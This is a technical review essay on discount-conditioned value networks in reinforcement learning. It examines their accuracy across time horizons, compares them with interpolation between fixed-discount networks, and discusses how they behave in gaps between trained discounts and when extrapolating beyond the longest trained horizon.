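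The thesis gives some idea of the size of the gap in its plots for the five games with longer-trained agents, which show two versions of the Γ-net beside the fixed-discount networks. In Asteroids, Atlantis and Centipede, the labels on the error axis start at about 0.8, so even the most accurate network's squared error was not far below four-fifths of the worst one's. The labels start at 0.6 in ChopperCommand and run from 0.25 to 1.75 in Qbert. Values can exceed 1 because the plots include the worst seed as well as the mean, and in Qbert a bad seed evidently mattered more than the network's design.

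Correlation is easier to interpret because it needs no normalising. The correlation axes are labelled from about 0.4 to 0.8 in Centipede, 0.5 to 0.8 in Asteroids and 0.6 to 1.0 in Qbert. At a correlation of 0.8, a straight-line fit to the predictions accounts for 64% of the variation in true value between states, and at 0.4 it accounts for 16%. These ranges include the fixed-discount networks, so much of the shortfall comes from the games, the frozen features or the training rather than from the discount input. A Γ-net can therefore be nearly as accurate as a fixed-discount network and still predict the value of a particular state poorly.

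### Design choices that mattered, and many that did not

The study varies three design choices, one at a time. The first is whether the network receives the discount as γ, as τ divided by 100, or as both. The second is the scale from which training draws its discounts, and the third is whether to scale the loss.

The last choice is how to combine the discount with the 512 features that describe the state. The simplest way is to append the discount to the features. The network can also first turn the discount into 16 learned numbers, as Xu and colleagues did, or into 512 numbers that each multiply one feature. The most elaborate version turns the discount into a 512-by-512 matrix that multiplies the feature vector.

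| Choice | Square wave | Centipede, agent trained for 25M frames | Five games, agents trained for 200M frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Both best at all horizons; γ alone beat τ alone at short horizons and lost at long ones | γ alone worst; τ alone about as good as both | Both best overall, except in Asteroids |
| Sampling | γ better at short horizons, τ at long ones; a mix did well at both | Same pattern, with the mix a compromise | τ better than γ except at very short horizons; the mix best overall |
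| Loss scaling | Helped short horizons, hurt long ones | Helped, and most at long horizons | Helped short horizons, hurt medium and long ones; Asteroids partly an exception |
| Combining discount and state | Not compared | Little difference, but the matrix learned slowly and did worse at long horizons | No consistent difference between appending and 16 learned numbers |

The result for the input arises because γ places long horizons close together, while τ does the same to short ones. For example, if the value doubles between horizons of 50 and 100 steps, a network with only γ has to double its output when its input changes by 0.01. On the square wave, though, γ outperformed τ up to much longer horizons than the authors had expected.

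The effect of loss scaling varied between games more than that of any other choice. In the main Centipede experiment, it clearly reduced both the error and the variation between seeds. It helped most at long horizons, which surprised Sherstan and colleagues. In the other games, its effect was mostly the same as on the square wave. Scaling also amplifies the network's output at the start of training. The network divides its output by 1 − γ, so at a horizon of 100 steps it multiplies the random output of an untrained network by 100. Multiplying the initial weights by 1 − γ fixed this and did not change the final accuracy. The researchers found that scaling did not help in every case, and they leave open how best to balance the horizons.

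They recommend appending both γ and τ to the features and sampling from both scales. If only long horizons matter, τ alone is enough for both the features and the sampling. But they stress that most configurations performed similarly. Better inputs or sampling can thus remove some error, but neither made a Γ-net clearly better than the fixed-discount networks on Atari.

### Averaging two fixed-discount networks did better

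The obvious alternative to a Γ-net is to interpolate linearly between the outputs of the two nearest fixed-discount networks. Sherstan and colleagues tested this on Centipede at horizons of 1.5, 3.5, 7.5, 15, 30, 50, 70 and 90 steps, using the nine networks they already had. At 70 steps, for example, the method combines the outputs of the 60-step and 80-step networks.

The weights depend on whether the interpolation is done in τ or in γ. A horizon of 70 steps is halfway between 60 and 80 in τ, so each network gets a weight of 50%. In γ, horizons of 60, 70 and 80 steps are 0.9833, 0.9857 and 0.9875, so the 60-step network gets 43% and the 80-step network 57%. The difference is larger at a horizon of 15 steps, where the weights are 50% each in τ, but in γ the shorter-horizon network gets 33% and the longer-horizon network 67%. Interpolating in τ and in γ worked about equally well, and both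 beat the Γ-net.

This result surprised the authors, because a neural network can follow the bend in a value curve and a straight line can't. They suspect that the fixed-discount networks were more accurate at their own horizons, by enough to make up for the straight line's error.

For the two reward streams used earlier, a single reward after 20 steps and a reward of 1 on every step, a straight line between the exact values at 60 and 80 steps is within about 2% of the true value at 70 steps on either scale. Halfway between 10 and 20 steps, or between 20 and 40, it is within about 11%. With fixed-discount networks this closely spaced, a Γ-net could gain only a few per cent over much of the range by following the curve instead of a straight line. If it was worse than those networks by more than that at the horizons they trained on, it would be less accurate than interpolating between them.

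Two other differences may have contributed. First, averaging two separately trained networks cancels some of their individual errors. An even average would halve the error variance if the errors were independent and equally large, but these networks shared training data and input features, so the real gain was probably smaller. Second, the nine fixed-discount networks used for interpolation have about 3.9 million weights in total, while one Γ-net has about 430,000. The comparison therefore doesn't show that interpolation beats a Γ-net of the same total size.

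Still, the result changed the authors' view of what Γ-nets are for. They had wanted to use them to describe an agent's situation through predictions at many timescales. They now think it is probably best to give the agent several fixed-discount predictions and let its policy network generalise between them, though a Γ-net might do the same job with fewer weights.

### The tests did not hold out any discounts

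Sherstan and colleagues tested whether one network can fit many discounts at once, but not whether it can estimate values at discounts skipped in training. In the Atari experiments, the algorithm drew whole numbers of steps when it sampled from the τ scale. All nine test horizons are whole numbers, so each was also a training horizon. In every update, each whole number from 2 to 99 had about a 3% chance of being included. Over the roughly 1.25 million updates in a run, the network trained at exactly 40 steps about 38,000 times, and at 100 steps in every update.

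The comparison with interpolation is only slightly closer to a test on new discounts. The Γ-net had again trained on five of the eight horizons, all whole numbers (15, 30, 50, 70 and 90 steps). It had also trained very near the other three, which correspond to γ = 0.33, 0.71 and 0.87, because draws from the γ scale are dense in that region. Interpolation still did better, even though all eight horizons were new to the fixed-discount networks.

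The gaps between trained horizons were also far too small to cause noticeable errors. With rewards of at most 1 per step, the curvature bound limits the error of linear interpolation between horizons of 99 and 100 steps to about 0.003, while the value can be as high as 100. Nearly all of the Γ-net's error must therefore come from fitting the values rather than from interpolating between trained discounts. The experiments support the paper's claim about timescales "within the training regime" only where training covers that regime as densely as it did there.

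### What later work adds

Several later projects train a network on random discounts but mostly judge it by an agent's performance. Sherstan attached a Γ-net to an Atari agent during training, as an extra task meant to improve the features the agent learned. Average scores rose in all five games tested. They went from 1,003 to 1,710 in Space Invaders and from 2,304 to 4,047 in Seaquest, but only from 115 to 124 in Breakout, where scores differed between runs by more than that increase. The agent did not use the predictions themselves, so the scores don't show whether the predictions were accurate.

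In the trading experiments of *Multi-Objective reward generalization* (2022), agents trained with random discounts seemed to generalise across them, but their performance consistently levelled off below that of agents trained with one fixed discount. The gap was wider when the agents could also bet on falling prices. This resembles the small loss in performance on Atari, though profit depends on much more than the accuracy of the value estimates.

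In *Meta-Value Learning*, Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023) train a network with a discount input to predict how well a player's current strategy will do as all the players keep learning. They expect training at many discounts to help the network tell apart strategies that look the same at one discount but different at another. Like a Γ-net with loss scaling, their network learns values multiplied by 1 − γ, but they draw γ from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1 and can come arbitrarily close to 1. About 6% of the draws have horizons above 100 steps and 2% above 1,000, compared with 1% and 0.1% if γ were uniform from 0 to 1. They evaluate the method by its play in repeated matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

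In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, the closest successor, Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) also regard accuracy across horizons as a problem. They train one model on a continuous range of discounts and many policies. It samples the agent's future state, assuming the process stops with probability 1 − γ after each step. The value is the expected reward in that state multiplied by τ, which amplifies errors at long horizons. At γ = 0.99, τ is 100, so an error of 0.01 in the expected reward becomes an error of 1 in the value.

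Farebrother and colleagues warn that covering many horizons with one model is difficult, because the variance grows with the horizon, which lowers the accuracy at each one and destabilises training. Their remedy is to build long-horizon predictions partly out of shorter ones. Ordinary bootstrapping at γ = 0.99 puts a weight of 1% on the observed next state and 99% on the model's own prediction from there, at the same discount. With a shorter discount of 0.9 to help, the weights become:

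- 1% on the next state,
- 9.9% on the model's prediction from the next state at γ = 0.9,
- 89.1% on a two-part prediction, which first jumps ahead using γ = 0.9 and then predicts at γ = 0.99 from wherever it lands.

A prediction at γ = 0.99 normally depends on an average of about 100 bootstrapping steps, each of which can pass on an error. With the new weights, the average falls to about nine. Each bootstrapping step now also brings in any error in the 10-step prediction, so the method relies on short horizons being easier to learn. The new target requires samples from the model's own predictions, and training applies it to only a small part of each batch. Farebrother and colleagues report that it consistently improves long-horizon predictions.

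*Separating value functions across time-scales* had already shown a similar benefit for fixed-discount heads that learn the differences between horizons. Sherstan and colleagues thought a Γ-net might get this benefit without a special target because its long and short horizons share weights, but their evaluation was too coarse to detect it. In other recent work, Samiei and colleagues update each of their ten value tables separately, so an error at one horizon cannot spread to another through shared weights.

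## What happens in a gap between trained discounts?

Sherstan and colleagues trained at so many discounts that every test horizon was close to trained horizons. The network described earlier is a harder case because it was trained on horizons from 1 to 20 steps and then only 100, with no discounts between γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99. Any curve with the right values at the trained discounts fits the training data equally well, whatever values it takes in that gap.

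Such curves can differ a lot. At a horizon of 50 steps (γ = 0.98), two straight lines between exact values at 20 and 100 steps give:

| Rewards | True value | Straight line in γ | Straight line in τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on every step | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| A single 1 after 60 steps | 0.298 | 0.422 | 0.234 |

Sherstan and colleagues recommend giving the network both γ and τ. Across the gap, its output can then follow a straight line in γ, a straight line in τ, or a blend of the two.

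A direct test would exclude a band of discounts from training and compare the network's output inside the band with Monte Carlo returns. None of the works cited here reports such a test, but a small change to the Centipede experiment would provide one. If training excluded all horizons between 20 and 60 steps, the experiment's 40-step test would fall inside a gap. The evidence so far is indirect and comes mostly from networks conditioned on something other than the discount, and from agents judged by their scores.

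### Networks tested on unseen goals

In the closest experiments, Schaul and colleagues withheld goals instead of discounts. They used small grid worlds where they could compute the true values. Their main measure was policy quality, the reward an agent earns when it chooses actions using the network's values, scaled so that random behaviour scores 0% and optimal behaviour 100%.

The interpolation experiment used a single 7-by-7 room with deadly lava squares. Each goal was a square to reach, shown to the network as a picture of the room with the agent on that square. Training used a random half of the goals. The first stage compressed the table of known values into seven numbers per state and seven per goal, whose products add up to roughly the right value. The second stage trained two networks to produce those numbers from the pictures. On the other half of the goals, the values reached what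 the paper calls a "useful level of quality".

However, withholding a random half of the goals is an easy test. If a withheld square has four open neighbours, the chance that all four are also withheld is only about 6%, so most of the missing goals were next to a trained one. This is closer to dense sampling than to a missing band.

Schaul and colleagues also withheld a whole region, training on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze and testing on goals in the fourth. Policy quality there was 24%, give or take 8 points, which is clearly better than random but far from optimal. The two experiments used different mazes and network designs, so the missing region may not explain all of the difference in results.

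Even the 24% depended on the network having already encountered the fourth room's squares as states. The network shared features between states and goals, so some of what it learned about a square as a state carried over to the same square as a goal. A discount-conditioned network wouldn't have this help, because discounts never appear as states. But a discount is a single number, and a gap has trained values on both sides, which should make the problem easier than an unseen room. The 24% is therefore a reason to be cautious about regions missing from training in general, but it doesn't reliably predict how well a network will do between trained discounts.

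A good policy can also come from inaccurate values. Schaul and colleagues varied how many numbers represented each state and goal. The policy became optimal with only a few, but the value error kept falling as they added more.

They also trained networks without access to true values. In one experiment, 12 demons each learned the values for one goal in a three-room world, and the network learned from the demons. Its mean squared error was 0.6 on those 12 goals and 0.4 on 25 unseen ones. The scale of these errors is unclear, and they may be normalised. With a single reward of 1 at the goal, true values lie between 0 and 1, so a network that always output 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.25.

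Training the network by bootstrapping from its own estimates tended to be unstable. One remedy was to fix the form of the output as γ raised to the distance between a learned vector for the state and one for the goal. The network then generalised well, though not perfectly, once it had trained on about a quarter of the state–goal pairs. This suggests one way to handle a gap between discounts. If the only reward is a 1 after d steps, a network that learns d and outputs γᵈ will be right at every discount, including those it never trained on. That formula would be wrong for a steady reward, so this only works if the designer knows roughly how rewards arrive.

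A gap at least takes little training to close. When Schaul and colleagues continued training on the unseen goals, the network did well after 1,000 samples, compared with 100,000 for a network trained from scratch. Closing a gap between discounts should be easier still, because any stored transition provides a target at the missing discounts.

### Networks tested on unseen tasks

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. In *Hypernetworks for Zero-shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Morissette and colleagues (2022) used one to generate a policy and a value function for a simulated robot from a description of its task, such as a target speed or the length of its torso. They first trained a separate agent on each task for a million steps, then fitted the hypernetwork to those agents' actions and values, with an extra loss that made each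 value consistent with the next reward and the next value.

For a running robot called the cheetah, the target speeds ranged from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.5, excluding zero, which gave 40 tasks. The experimenters withheld six of these (15%) at random. A withheld speed away from the ends of the range had trained speeds immediately on both sides about three times in four, so wide gaps were rare. On withheld tasks, the generated policies often did nearly as well as agents trained on those tasks, and they clearly beat a network that received the same task description as an ordinary input.

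The advantage over an ordinary input may not carry over to discounts. The Γ-net that turned the discount into a matrix of weights did worse at long horizons than simpler designs. The results may differ because each robot task needs its own behaviour, whereas the Γ-nets estimated the value of one fixed policy.

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues kept γ at 0.99 throughout and scored the policies by the reward they earned. Leaving out the generated value function and its consistency loss reduced that reward only slightly. High scores on withheld tasks are therefore weak evidence that the generated values were accurate for those tasks.

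### The discount factor as an economic parameter

Economists often need to solve the same model under many assumptions about how patient people are. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (Scheidegger, 2026) explains how to do this with a surrogate, a fast network that replaces a model that is slow to solve. The surrogate takes the model's parameters as extra inputs. In one exercise, these include the discount factor β, which ranges from 0.92 to 0.99 (horizons of 12.5 to 100 periods). The other inputs are capital, productivity and how long productivity shocks last. The output is the share of production to invest.

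Training draws parameters from across the whole range, so there is no gap. For each draw, it penalises violations of the Euler equation, which holds when a household can't do better by moving some consumption between this period and the next.

In this exercise, Scheidegger simulates data from the trained network at known parameters and checks whether the estimation method recovers them. If the network's savings were too high at the true β, the same error would affect both the simulated data and the estimate, and the check would still succeed. Scheidegger therefore calls it a self-consistency test. It does not measure the network's error across the range of β or at its ends.

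Savings rates are also much easier to interpolate than values. In a simple version of this model, where capital wears out completely each period, the exact savings rate is a constant times β. That rate rises by less than 8% between β = 0.92 and β = 0.99, while the value of a steady reward rises eightfold. So an accurate savings rate in a gap would not imply an accurate value there.

Scheidegger also covers Gaussian processes, a statistical method of interpolation that gives an error estimate with every prediction. As a query moves away from the training points, the prediction returns to a default value and the error estimate widens. An ordinary value network provides no error estimate, so its output doesn't show when a query falls in a gap. The Gaussian process estimate also has limits, because its width far from the data depends on settings fitted elsewhere.

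### A discount that moves during training

The meta-gradient method of Xu and colleagues updates the agent using the current γ, then evaluates the result on the next batch of experience using a fixed reference discount. It then shifts γ in the direction that would have improved the result. The network trains at one discount at a time, so it may never train at some discounts in the range and may stop training at others early in the run.

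Suppose γ stays at 0.95 while the agent performs poorly and earns a reward of 0.2 per step. γ then rises quickly to 0.99, and the agent improves until it earns 1 per step. The last targets at γ = 0.95 were about 4, but the correct value is now 20. If the network's output at 0.95 has not changed since, its values at the two discounts are 4 and 100, and the formula for a single delayed reward gives a delay of 78 steps. With the correct values of 20 and 100, it gives 39. The extra 39 steps are an artifact of when the network trained at each discount. Any value the network interpolates between 0.95 and 0.99 also depends on the outdated value at 0.95.

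Nearby discounts produce similar inputs. The network represents γ with 16 learned numbers, each proportional to γ, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 changes each number by only 0.5%.

Without this input, the agent scored worse on Atari than one with a fixed discount, which fits the worry about outdated estimates. But the ablation removed the input from both the policy and the value function, so it can't show how much each removal contributed to the lower scores. The agent also used the network only at the current γ, so its scores don't depend on the network's outputs at discounts that γ skipped or had moved away from.

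### Separate heads avoid the gap

Several methods from 2026 use a fixed list of discounts and never query a value between them. Samiei and colleagues keep a table for each discount. *Q(γ_H)* (Albelaihi and Altahhan, 2026) uses either five linear heads with discounts from 0.70 to 0.99 or three heads on a shared deep network with discounts of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. Albelaihi and Altahhan say they chose separate heads so that each can keep its standard learning rule. Neither paper compares its method with a network that takes γ as an input, so these designs are not evidence that conditioned networks fail between trained discounts.

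Both methods choose actions from a weighted average of the heads, with weights that depend on the state. In *Q(γ_H)*, the weights shift towards longer horizons when one action looks clearly better than the others. Such an average is not the value at an intermediate discount. For example, an equal mix of heads at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 has an average discount of 0.945, which corresponds to a horizon of 18 steps. For a reward of 1 on every step, the mix gives 55, while the value at γ = 0.945 is 18. The mix also gives a reward 50 steps away a weight of 0.31 instead of 0.06. Albelaihi and Altahhan say that their average discount only summarises the weights.

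The heads in the two systems also estimate values under different policies. Samiei and colleagues update every table under the agent's actual policy, so differences between the tables reflect only the timescale and any learning error. In *Q(γ_H)*, each head's estimate assumes that future actions will be the best ones at that head's discount. Estimates from two of its heads can therefore differ because they describe different behaviour, which makes them unsuitable for a timing readout that assumes one fixed policy.

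Adding heads made little difference to performance. On MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, episodes averaged 203.6 steps over training with five heads and 204.2 with three. With 20 random seeds instead of 10, three heads did slightly better. An agent can evidently act well with only a few discounts, but the result doesn't show whether values interpolated between them are accurate.

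### Hyperbolic values from a short list of discounts

Some uses, such as hyperbolic discounting, need values at every discount. Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k controls how quickly the weight falls. When k = 1, this weight equals the area under the curve γᵗ between γ = 0 and γ = 1, so for a fixed policy, the hyperbolic value of a state is the area under its curve of value against γ. For other values of k, some parts of the curve count more than others.

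Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic discounting and learning over multiple horizons*, used this relation to build hyperbolic values from a finite set of discounts. As *Decoupling Time and Risk* sets out the calculation, each value is multiplied by the distance to the next lower discount, and the products are added up. With nine discounts whose horizons double from 2 to 512 steps, the sum gives these weights:

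| Delay of the reward (steps) | Exact weight | Sum using the upper end of each interval | Sum using the average of both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.665 | 0.498 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.129 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0125 | 0.0089 |
| 1,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00036 | 0.00020 |

The basic sum overweights rewards up to 100 steps away because it applies the value at the top of each interval to the whole interval, and γᵗ rises with γ. Averaging the values at the two ends removes most of this error. Neither version is accurate at 1,000 steps, because the list has no γ above 0.998. At very long delays, the approximate weight shrinks by the same factor on every step, as in ordinary discounting at the largest γ in the list.

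With a steady reward of 1 per step, the basic sum depends only on how many discounts are in the list. Each of the nine discounts contributes exactly 1, so the total is 9, and adding a tenth head with a horizon of 1,024 steps would make it 10. The exact hyperbolic value is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* also criticises how Fedus and colleagues use these values to choose actions. Their agent restarts the hyperbolic discount at every step, so it may abandon a plan that was best at the start. Following the original plan requires shifting weight towards longer horizons as time passes. In the nine-discount example, the 2-step head's weight falls from 50% at the start to 0.4% after ten steps, while the combined weight of heads with horizons of 64 steps or more rises from 3% to 20%. This correction improved scores in 39 of 50 Atari games, with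 a median gain of 18%. It also makes the result depend more on the long-horizon values, which are usually harder to learn.

A discount-conditioned network could supply hundreds of terms instead of nine, which would reduce the error of the sum but add the network's own errors at untrained discounts. These errors affect the hyperbolic value fairly little because it is the area under a curve. For a steady reward, a straight line in γ between horizons of 20 and 100 steps overestimates the value at 50 steps by 60%. But the gap is only 0.04 wide in γ, so the area up to γ = 0.99 is only 17% too large. A timing readout that uses the value at 50 steps would have the full 60% error in its input.

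## What happens beyond the longest trained horizon?

Beyond the longest trained horizon, a network has training data on only one side of the query, unlike in a gap between trained discounts, and the query can be many times longer than any horizon in training. Suppose training stops at γ = 0.99, a horizon of 100 steps, and someone asks for the value at γ = 0.999, a horizon of 1,000. The query is only 0.009 outside the trained range in γ, but in τ it is ten times the largest trained input. Sherstan and colleagues limit their claim to the trained range, so it doesn't cover such a query.

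Values at the trained horizons may barely reflect the rewards that matter at a longer, untrained one. A reward of 1 after 1,000 steps adds 0.00004 to the value at γ = 0.99 and 0.37 to the value at γ = 0.999. A trained network's error at γ = 0.99 will nearly always be larger than 0.00004, which would hide that reward.

### Extending a straight line to 1,000 steps

The simplest way to extrapolate is to draw a straight line through the exact values at γ = 0.98 and γ = 0.99 and extend it to γ = 0.999. The result depends on the scale used to draw the line. Each scale's line is also the exact value curve of a particular reward stream, given in the second column.

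| Straight line | Rewards for which it is exact | A reward of 1 on every step (truth 1,000) | A single 1 after 100 steps (truth 0.905) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V against γ | One reward now and one on the next step | 145 | 0.576 |
| V against log τ | One reward now, then rewards that shrink as 1/delay | 266 | 1.14 |
| V against τ | The same reward on every step, plus an extra one now | 1,000 | 4.57 |
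| log V against log γ | A single reward after a fixed delay | 185 | 0.905 |

For the steady reward, the line in γ passes through 50 and 100, so its formula is −4,850 + 5,000γ. This is the exact value of losing 4,850 now and gaining 5,000 on the next step. Because no rewards follow, a longer horizon adds little, and the line reaches only 145.

The line in τ has the opposite fault. For the single reward, it gives the value of losing 0.10 now and gaining 0.0047 on every step forever. At a horizon of 1,000 steps those gains add up to more than 4, although a single reward of 1 can never be worth more than 1. Choosing the input scale therefore means assuming something about rewards that the training data barely reflects.

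The estimate also depends on whether the network learns V or the rescaled value (1 − γ)V. If the rescaled value is linear in γ, as a + bγ, dividing by 1 − γ gives V = (a + b)τ − b, which is linear in τ, so the estimate for the single reward is again 4.57. If the rescaled value is linear in τ, the estimate is 21.8. Even if the rescaled value stays constant beyond γ = 0.99, dividing by 0.001 instead of 0.01 makes V ten times as large, so the estimate is 3.66. All three extrapolations are exact for the steady reward, because its rescaled value is 1 at every discount.

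If rewards are never negative, the straight line through two trained discounts on logarithmic axes gives an upper bound on the true value between them and a lower bound beyond them. The true value at 0.999 must then be at least 185 in the first example and 0.905 in the second, so both estimates from the line in γ are too low.

The value beyond the longest trained horizon has an upper limit only if rewards are capped, and even then the limit can be very high. Suppose a stream gives an immediate reward of 0.132, then nothing until step 603, and a reward of 1 on every step from then on. At γ = 0.98 and γ = 0.99, its values are within 0.001 of those of a single reward of 1 at step 100. At γ = 0.999, its value is 547.

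Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, treat this as a general problem. For any finite training range, infinitely many functions agree within any chosen tolerance inside it but differ by any amount outside it. They prove that when the differences inside the range are small compared with the noise, no test on data from that range can reliably pick the right function. This limit also applies to cross-validation, which tests a model on withheld data from the same range.

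One experiment by Aguilar and colleagues closely resembles the choice between γ and τ. The functions x² and 4ˣ⁻¹ are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and close in between. They fitted straight lines to noisy data from that interval and tested the fits from x = 2 to x = 10. When they took logarithms of both x and y, the error was 3.2% for data from x² and 99.8% for data from the exponential. When they took the logarithm of y only, the error was 12.8% for the exponential and over 9,999% for x².

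A neural network given both logarithms still had an error of 83.3% on x². The logarithms made the target a straight line, but the network did not extend it.

### What trained networks do outside their data

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is made up of a finite number of linear pieces, so its output eventually becomes exactly linear along any straight path through its inputs.

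Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that a ReLU network's output becomes nearly linear soon after the training data ends. Their theorem covers an idealised two-layer network of infinite width, trained on squared error in infinitely small steps. As a query moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, the slope of the output approaches a constant, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range with an R² always above 0.99.

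The theorem covers the case where the whole input moves away from the origin, whereas a longer horizon changes only one or two numbers and leaves the state description unchanged. If τ is an input, going from 100 to 1,000 steps is still a large change along one axis, so a plain ReLU network should become roughly linear in τ. If γ is the only discount input, the query stays close to the training data because γ never exceeds 1. The network will probably continue whatever slope it had near γ = 0.99. For the steady reward, extending the true slope at that point would give a value of 190 at γ = 0.999.

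Even when the true value is linear in τ, the network may learn the wrong line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues prove that their idealised network learns a linear function correctly everywhere if its training data covers every direction from the origin. In their experiments, the error was much larger when some inputs always had the same sign or never varied. Horizons are always positive, so a value network's training data does not meet this condition.

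Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, adds an exception to the theorem for queries close to the origin, where extrapolation can be quadratic instead of linear. This is unlikely to matter for a value network, since the whole input, including the state features, would have to be near zero.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on x² between −3 and 3, where the targets run from 0 to 9. Outside that range, a network of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off at both ends, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network that saturates therefore does not necessarily hold the last value it learned.

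They also tested GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that is common in language models. A single GELU unit grows in only one direction, but a network normally combines units that grow in opposite directions. Of the 15 networks tested, 14 grew without limit on both sides. At x = 200, one of them returned about 1,100, but the true value is 40,000.

Layer normalisation rescales the activity within a layer to a standard size, which stops a very large input from producing a very large output. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that a single such layer anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its average output bounded, however far the query is from the data. In their tests on three one-input functions (a sine wave, a straight line and a quadratic), plain ReLU networks continued the local trend, while networks with layer normalisation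 soon levelled off.

The outputs also levelled off when the target was a straight line, so a normalised value network with τ as an input might level off far below 1,000 for the steady reward. The theorem rules out infinite outputs, but its bound grows with the size of the training set and can be far too loose to show whether a particular value is plausible.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that when networks took high-dimensional inputs such as images and text, their outputs tended to drift towards one constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant is the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input, which for squared error is the average training target. The pattern held across eight datasets and three loss functions.

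On unfamiliar inputs, a network's output tends to drift towards a constant because the layers' weights respond mainly to the few directions in which training inputs vary. Unfamiliar inputs align less with these directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's constant terms dominate the output. Kang and colleagues found an exception in networks that estimated age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved the estimates towards the constant, but adding speckled noise moved them away from it. The researchers suspect that the networks processed the speckles as wrinkles.

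If a value network drifted this way, its estimate could fall as the horizon grew. With a reward of 1 on every step and training horizons drawn evenly from 1 to 100 steps, the average target is about 50. As the horizon grew from 100 to 1,000 steps, the estimate would move from 100 back towards 50, while the correct value would rise to 1,000. If rewards are non-negative, the true value never falls as γ rises, so such a fall would at least be easy to recognise as an error.

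Rocha and colleagues attribute the conflicting findings to differences in conditions. Outputs grow without limit in networks that predict an unbounded number from a few inputs and have no normalisation. They settle near a constant when the inputs are high-dimensional or when normalisation limits the signal. A discount-conditioned network combines both kinds of input, since it may receive hundreds of state features but only one or two numbers for the discount. The state features still resemble those in training when the horizon is longer, whereas the image experiments changed the entire image, so they are weak evidence that a new discount alone would cause a drift. Linear growth seems likelier in a plain ReLU network that receives τ, and a plateau likelier in one with layer normalisation.

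### Adding terms instead of extending a line

A designer could train at γ = 0.999, since any stored transition provides a target there. Tang and colleagues discuss why people often don't do this. In many simulated-robot tasks, episodes last 1,000 steps but the usual discount is 0.99. Raising it to 0.999 rarely works well, possibly because the estimates become noisier or the values of different actions become harder to tell apart.

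Their alternative builds the long-horizon value from short-horizon values at later states. Write β for the discount at which values are available and γ for the longer one. Applying the identity between two discounts repeatedly gives

V_γ = V_β + AV_β + A²V_β + …, where A = (γ − β)(I − βP)⁻¹P.

Applying A to the values takes the expected value a random number of steps ahead, 1/(1 − β) on average, and multiplies it by (γ − β)/(1 − β). For β = 0.99 and γ = 0.999, the average jump is 100 steps and the multiplier is 0.009/0.01 = 0.9. The long-horizon value is therefore the current state's value at β = 0.99, plus 0.9 times the expected value an average of 100 steps later, plus 0.81 times the expected value an average of 200 steps later, and so on.

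The sum converges to the right answer regardless of when rewards arrive. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error after n terms is at most 0.9ⁿ × 1,000. The multiplier is 1 minus the ratio of the shorter horizon to the longer one, which is 0.9 for a tenfold increase in horizon and would be 0.5 for a doubling.

| Terms | A reward of 1 on every step (truth 1,000) | A single 1 after 100 steps (truth 0.905) |
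|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.366 |
| 2 | 190 | 0.699 |
| 3 | 271 | 0.849 |
| 5 | 410 | 0.903 |
| 10 | 651 | 0.905 |
| 44 | 990 | 0.905 |

The steady reward is the worst case and needs 44 terms to come within 1% of the correct value, while the single reward needs five. For a reward after t steps, the sum is the Taylor expansion of γᵗ, and later rewards need more terms. A reward after 1,000 steps takes 18 terms to reach 99% of its correct weight.

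The method has drawbacks that querying a network does not. The tenth term uses values about 900 steps ahead, so it requires either recorded runs of that length or a model that can predict states that far ahead. Errors also add up, so if every value at γ = 0.99 is too high by 0.01, the full sum is too high by 0.1.

Random variation between runs also limits how many terms are useful. Tang and colleagues tested this in a random environment with ten states, using values at γ = 0.2 to estimate values at γ = 0.8, with ten sampled runs. The error kept shrinking as they added terms when they calculated the values exactly, but with sampled runs it shrank at first and then rose slightly. The best number of terms was smaller when the short-horizon values were noisier.

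### Composing short predictions

A predictive model can supply the distant states instead. In 2020, Janner, Mordatch and Levine introduced γ-models, which sample the agent's state at a random future time, as does the later model of Farebrother and colleagues. Thakoor and colleagues later called such models geometric horizon models because the random time follows a geometric distribution.

A model trained at γ = 0.99 can be used to estimate values at γ = 0.999 by chaining short jumps. One samples a state about 100 steps ahead, samples again from there, and continues. The rewards in the sampled states get weights of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, and multiplying the weighted sum by 1,000 gives the value. As Tang and colleagues point out, this is the Taylor expansion again, so it converges at the same rate. After ten jumps, 35% of the weight is still missing. Each jump after the first also starts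 from a state the model generated, so an impossible state early in the chain can corrupt all the later samples.

According to Farebrother and colleagues, Thakoor's early experiments used only four trained policies, two separate models with horizons of 5 and 10 steps, and chains of at most two policies.

*Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* extends this to a continuous range of horizons up to 25 times as long. An agent with many trained policies uses the model to compare plans such as "head for this point, then for that one", and each part of a plan can have its own horizon. In the general formula, the last policy runs until the process ends, so its prediction must use the full discount. This is the long-horizon prediction that composition was meant to avoid.

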